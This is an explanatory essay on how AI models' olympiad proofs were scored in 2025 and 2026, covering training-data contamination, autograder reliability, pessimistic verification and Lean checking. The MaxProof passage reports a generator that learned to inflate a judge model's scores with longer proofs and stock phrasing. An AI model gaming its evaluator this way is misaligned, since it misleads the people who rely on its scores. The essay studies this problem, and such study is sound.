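The problems from all three contests were public before DeepSeek released the model, and its training problems came from a forum that collects contest problems. Shao and colleagues do not report screening the training set for test problems. If a test problem was included, even without its solution, the model would have been trained on its own attempts at that problem, as scored by the verifier.

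Models can score much higher on familiar problems. When Luong and colleagues reworded existing olympiad problems for a separate test with short answers, every model's score fell. On the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the USAMO problems and 11.1% on the new ones, though the new problems may also have been harder.

DeepSeek does not report separate scores for the older and new problems, but the total sets a lower limit on the score for the new ones. A score of 61.9% is 130 points, and the 12 older problems are worth at most 84. Even if DeepSeekMath-V2 got full marks on those, it earned 46 of the 126 points for the new problems, or 36.5%. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the best publicly available model that Luong and colleagues tested, scored 31.7% on them. Memorization therefore cannot explain the whole result, unless the new problems had also leaked or DeepSeek's experts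 graded generously.

### Tests by outsiders

Anyone with enough hardware can run the model. *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (Willison, 2025) describes a 689 GB download with 685 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2 licence. Open weights can answer doubts about DeepSeek's grading if others test the model.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA regraded DeepSeek's published proofs for IMO-ProofBench. They used an autograder, a language model that takes the place of a human grader, to score each proof 64 times. The proofs received 99.5% on the basic half and 57.7% on the advanced half, close to DeepSeek's figures. But the plain average on the advanced half was 73.8%, which Yang and colleagues considered too generous, so they adopted a new rule that gives a proof 0 if any of its 64 scores is 0. They chose the rule partly because it brought the result closer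 to the human score of 61.9%, so the agreement cannot independently confirm that score.

The autograder, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, was also related to the model under test. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained it with DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward method.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) evaluated DeepSeekMath-V2 on IMO-ProofBench in *QED-Nano*, using Gemini 3 Pro as the autograder. The model averaged 57.9% over three attempts, far below the roughly 80% implied by DeepSeek's scores for the benchmark's two halves. Qu and colleagues mention no search for this model, and the lack of search probably explains most of the gap, though the change of grader may also matter.

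They also tried DeepSeek's search on their own 4-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 40% to 54%, with 17 times as many tokens per problem, so the search can also help a model it wasn't built for. Neither test had independent human graders mark new proofs from DeepSeek's full search, which would be the most useful check on its contest scores.

### The same recipe in 2026

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 applies the method to a much smaller model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at a time. Yang and colleagues trained it partly on proofs and proof checks written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, then ran DeepSeek's search with somewhat different settings. The model scored 35 points on IMO 2025. An autograder marked a long calculation on problem 2 because a person would have struggled to verify every step. One of the paper's authors, a former IMO gold medallist, graded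 the rest.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, changed more of the method. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's M3 model scored 35 on IMO 2025 and 36 on USAMO 2026, each out of 42. According to Engineer's Codex, the model scored 27 and 26 without the search. Automatic graders apparently awarded the IMO score, since the LLM Stats leaderboard *IMO 2025*, which lists it, describes two judge models and counts the lower of their marks.

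MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that the company's models were not yet good enough at checking proofs to supply their own reward, so MiniMax used outside models as verifiers and took the lowest of their scores. An earlier attempt with a single judge had gone wrong because the generator learned to write in ways that raised the judge's scores. During that training, the share of proofs that the judge rated highly but an independent scorer rated poorly rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs nearly tripled in length, and the share that opened with "We are given" went from 10% to 90%. DeepSeek also trained its generator against its own verifier, which it retrained in every round, but it published no comparable measurements.

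MiniMax later trained M3 to check proofs as well, with a different safeguard against invented errors. Matching the known errors in a proof accounts for 70% of the reward, and a correct overall verdict accounts for the other 30%. A correct verdict with invented errors can therefore still receive 0.3, where DeepSeek's multiplied reward would give 0. MiniMax's search is much smaller than DeepSeek's. It typically starts with 32 proofs and adds eight in each of up to ten rounds, for a total of at most 112 proofs. It stops early only when two proofs pass every check, because the verifier may have wrongly accepted one of them.

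The best test of the general method came at IMO 2026, on new problems, under the contest's time limit and with official graders. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry, which combined three versions of one model in a search modelled on DeepSeek's. The system scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, with full marks on problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and one point each on 3 and 6. It produced the four complete proofs within 76 minutes. The whole run used about 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one GPU for more than six months.

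Moshkov and colleagues kept most of DeepSeek's reward for the version they trained by reinforcement learning, but set the weight on self-assessment to zero. A gold-level result was evidently possible without rewarding self-assessment. However, they did not report a matching run that included this reward, and their system used separate verification calls, so it had less need for a generator that judges its own proofs well.

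The system accepted a proof only after it passed 16 checks, split between two versions of the model. When time ran out, the system's verifiers put its total at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. A separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards also gave about 32. The extra points all came from problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave credit that the official graders did not. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the error to a shared blind spot, which more votes from similar models would not remove.

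## Deciding whether a machine's proof deserves its score

At IMO 2026, official graders corrected the score that NVIDIA's models had given their own system. Official graders did not check OpenAI's or DeepSeek's results from 2025. They did check Google's, but people still disagreed about what the IMO had certified.

### What the IMO certified in 2025

In late June 2025, before the contest, Joseph Myers explained how machine proofs should be graded in the thread Jiang had opened. He said the coordinators who had marked students' work on a problem should also mark the machine's. A system that makes many attempts should choose among them itself and give the coordinators no more pages than a person might. Myers added that comparable scores require the same confidential marking schemes, so companies needed to approach the organisers well in advance.

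Google came closest to this. Google DeepMind announced that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its results by the criteria they used for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed its score of 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

Some graders objected to the word "officially". An Australian volunteer who helped mark the contest wrote, in *IMO 2025: old and new friends, the Sunshine Coast, and AI*, that such claims were "misrepresentations at best". The volunteer argued that consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from grading through channels that all the responsible officials endorse. At the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot. Another grader described the same scene and objected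 that such marks bypass normal coordination.

Neither account names the company with the laptops, so neither shows that Google's proofs were marked this way. Dolinar's confirmation also makes it hard to dismiss the score as a favour from one or two coordinators, but it does not show how closely the grading followed the normal procedure.

Dolinar also said in the IMO's closing statement that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of compute, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. The IMO could say that a correct proof is valid whoever produces it, so its certification covered the text of the proofs, not how they were produced. A correct proof earns 7 points whether a model wrote it alone in an hour or an employee steered the model through a thousand drafts. We know more about how a student earned a 7, because invigilators watch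 the student write.

Certification also doesn't show which companies withheld their results. Before the contest, Kevin Buzzard worried that companies with poor results would not announce them. The IMO, by contrast, publishes every student's score, including zeros.

### Three medallists and a public file

OpenAI chose its own graders. Scientific American (2025) reports that three former IMO medallists graded the proofs, which the company posted online. According to Alexander Wei, they marked each proof independently and finalized its score only once they all agreed. Myers did not think that any of the contest's 91 coordinators had taken part in the grading.

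Former medallists can recognise a correct proof, but without the marking scheme they can't know what the coordinators would have deducted for a small omission. Chen, who graded Problem 3, calls that year's marking scheme harsh. He had to fetch the problem captain several times to assure a leader that it was that strict. Small differences in wording counted, so the grader had to establish, for example, whether a student had proved a claim for some prime, for all sufficiently large primes or for all odd primes. Clipped prose like OpenAI's leaves more room for doubt about such details.

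A score of 35 was just enough for gold and 34 earned silver, so losing a single point would have changed the medal even if all five proofs were essentially right. If a strict coordinator had a 5% chance of taking a point off each proof, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one point would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Outsiders could check the mathematics in the published proofs, though not the exact score. One reader who went through both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 expected all of them to earn 7, although OpenAI's answer to problem 4 went on for a long time without making progress. The complaints were mainly about style. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, compared OpenAI's proofs to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances, but thought Google's could go into a textbook with little editing. In Jiang's thread, one participant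 could not understand OpenAI's proofs at all and concluded that the score depended on how charitable the grader was. Jiang, who had only skimmed them, found the style efficient and clear.

None of these readers identified a false step. This is decent evidence that the five proofs are correct, since the file was public and many mathematically trained people had a reason to look for errors in it. It is weaker evidence that a coordinator would have given every proof a 7.

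### The dispute over timing

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, soon after the students had received their medals. After speaking with the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, Myers reported with her agreement that the Jury and coordinators generally felt it was rude and inappropriate to announce so close to the contest. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Harmonic, a company that had cooperated with the IMO, said the IMO Board had asked participating companies to hold their results until 28 July.

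Willison records both companies' replies. Noam Brown said that OpenAI had spoken to an IMO board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody had requested a later date. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said that Google had held back out of respect for the Board's original request and then received permission to publish. Google published on Monday 21 July, also within the week.

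These accounts are compatible. The cooperating companies had agreed terms with the IMO, and OpenAI was not one of them. According to Brown, the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on natural-language reasoning, and nobody offered it a natural-language alternative. OpenAI may have followed the only request it received, but it could also have asked what the organisers wanted.

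That same month, a committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) discussed AI companies due to compete at its own event. According to the minutes (IOI, 2025), a member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning, with lack of transparency among the main concerns.

### Language models as graders

Experts read too slowly for most testing. Chen's table had about 100 scripts on one problem, and a single run of DeepSeek's search can produce thousands of drafts. Mathematicians may also refuse to read AI proofs. In Jiang's thread, Chris Birkbeck said he would not spend more than about ten minutes on an AI's natural-language proof of something he really cared about. Just before, Jason Rute had argued that a system must either be right often enough to be worth reading or filter out its own wrong proofs.

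An autograder could do this filtering, but its reliability depends heavily on what it receives along with the proof. Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in two ways. Their grading system for IMO-ProofBench reads the proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 public models, its average scores correlated with human averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 would be perfect.

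IMO-GradingBench is a set of 1,000 proofs with human grades. A model receives only the problem and the proof, and must classify the proof as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best models matched the human graders' category only a little more than half the time.

The two results are consistent because errors on individual proofs can cancel out in an average. A grader that scores some proofs too high and others too low can still rank 14 models in nearly the right order. But an olympiad score is the sum of only six proof scores, and at a medal boundary one wrong mark decides the outcome. An autograder that is accurate enough to rank models may therefore be too inaccurate to award medals.

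*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, a study led from Berkeley, measured how far autograders' scores differ from experts' scores. Experts scored 435 proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. Three models had written the proofs, which covered 145 problems from six competitions. The study then varied the grading model, its instructions and the material it received. The best autograder used a strong reasoning model with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combined the scores from several runs. Its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.926 points per proof.

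An error of nearly a point is large when one point separates gold from silver. The autograder was much more useful for choosing among drafts. When it picked the best of 16 proofs of a problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points by the experts' scores. A simple grader that only marked proofs right or wrong chose proofs averaging 2.48, and picking by the experts' own scores would have given 4.62. These figures come from 2025 models, and newer ones probably grade better.

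### Why one objection can be enough

The most damaging mistake an autograder can make is to accept a flawed proof, and fluent writing makes that mistake easy. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl describes asking chatbots about her own field. Their arguments were clear and usually right on standard topics, but subtly wrong at the research frontier. Every model she asked made the same mistaken assumption about certain infinite-dimensional categories. If several such models voted on a proof that relied on this assumption, they might well pass it unanimously.

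In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) propose having a model check the same proof several times in parallel and rejecting the proof if any check reports an error. They reason that models mostly fail as graders by overlooking errors, so one check that reports an error deserves more weight than several that find none.

A hypothetical example shows how this differs from a majority vote. Suppose each check finds the error in a flawed proof 40% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound proof 5% of the time, and the checks are independent.

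| Rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 60% | 5% |
| Majority of five checks | 68% | 0.1% |
| All five checks must pass | 8% | 23% |

The majority vote accepts more flawed proofs than a single check does, because most checks miss the error and voting makes a miss even more likely. Requiring all five checks to pass sharply reduces false acceptances but rejects nearly a quarter of the sound proofs. That loss is acceptable for a system that can write more drafts, but not for a student with only one script.

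When sound proofs are rare, many of the proofs that even the strict rule accepts are wrong. If only 10 of 100 drafts are sound, the rule accepts about 8 of them along with 7 flawed ones, so nearly half of the accepted proofs are wrong. Adding more checks would not catch errors that every check misses.

Huang, Tang and colleagues report that their rule improved results on several sets of graded proofs. They also examined cases in which a strong model had rejected a proof that the human label called correct. In most of these cases the label was wrong, because the human graders had accepted a flawed proof. Strictness therefore led to fewer correct proofs being rejected than it first appeared.

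### IMO 2026

At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, several systems reached the maximum score, but different kinds of graders judged them.

| System | Result | Who or what judged the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers |
| NVIDIA's entry | 30 | IMO organisers |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | full credit on all six problems | three models, then human experts |
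| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | two models, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Axiom Math's AxiomProver | six solutions | Lean |

Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, were the first to announce their scores. AFP reports that only seven of the 666 students matched them. The conditions were clearer than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, had to submit within a set time, and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited any human intervention during the test.

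If followed, these conditions address two of the doubts from 2025, about who graded the proofs and whether people helped. But AFP's report does not mention anyone observing the companies' runs to check that people did not help. None of the six notices that the IMO (2026) posted on its public site from mid-May to late July was about rules for AI entries. The companies' statements are therefore the main evidence of what changed.

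The official score also applies to a particular system. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that Xiaohongshu planned to release dots-note-3.0 openly. The company published a preview on 14 August. Van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, explains that the perfect score came from a separate branch of the model, running inside a purpose-built program that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Someone who downloads the preview does not get the system that scored 42. Google's and OpenAI's 2025 runs used no tools, so the rise from 35 to 42 reflects different conditions as well as better models.

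The unofficial results depend more on autograders. For Claude Opus 5, a panel of three models passed all 24 solutions, and experts then gave full credit to one solution per problem. The human check confirms that the model solved all six problems, but it is weaker evidence that the other 18 solutions are correct. Even if one in five of the accepted proofs were flawed, six picked at random would all be correct about a quarter of the time.

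GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the table comes from *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, a comparison by Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs without knowing which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. Hiding the models' names prevents open favouritism, but GPT-5.5 may still share blind spots with a newer model from the same company. Cline also repaired faults in its testing software after a first round of results. That made the comparison between models fairer, but students at the olympiad get no second attempt when their equipment fails. Cline says that other groups independently reproduced GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score with different software, which makes a lucky run less likely.

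NVIDIA's entry is the best available test of autograders under contest conditions, because official marks exist for the same proofs. The two extra points from the grading models did not affect the medal, but the same error would have raised a system that deserved 28, one point below the gold cutoff, from silver to gold.

AxiomProver avoided this problem because Lean checked every step of its six solutions. A person still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the contest's wording, but that takes much less time than reading six proofs. Riehl illustrates this with an imagined letter from a stranger in India who claims to have proved a theorem. She would need hours to study the proof carefully if it were in prose, but if it were written in a proof assistant's language, she would need to understand only the terms in the theorem's statement. She concludes that mathematicians should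 demand formal verification of AI proofs whenever accuracy matters.

Companies often released the major AI proofs of late 2026 with Lean versions.
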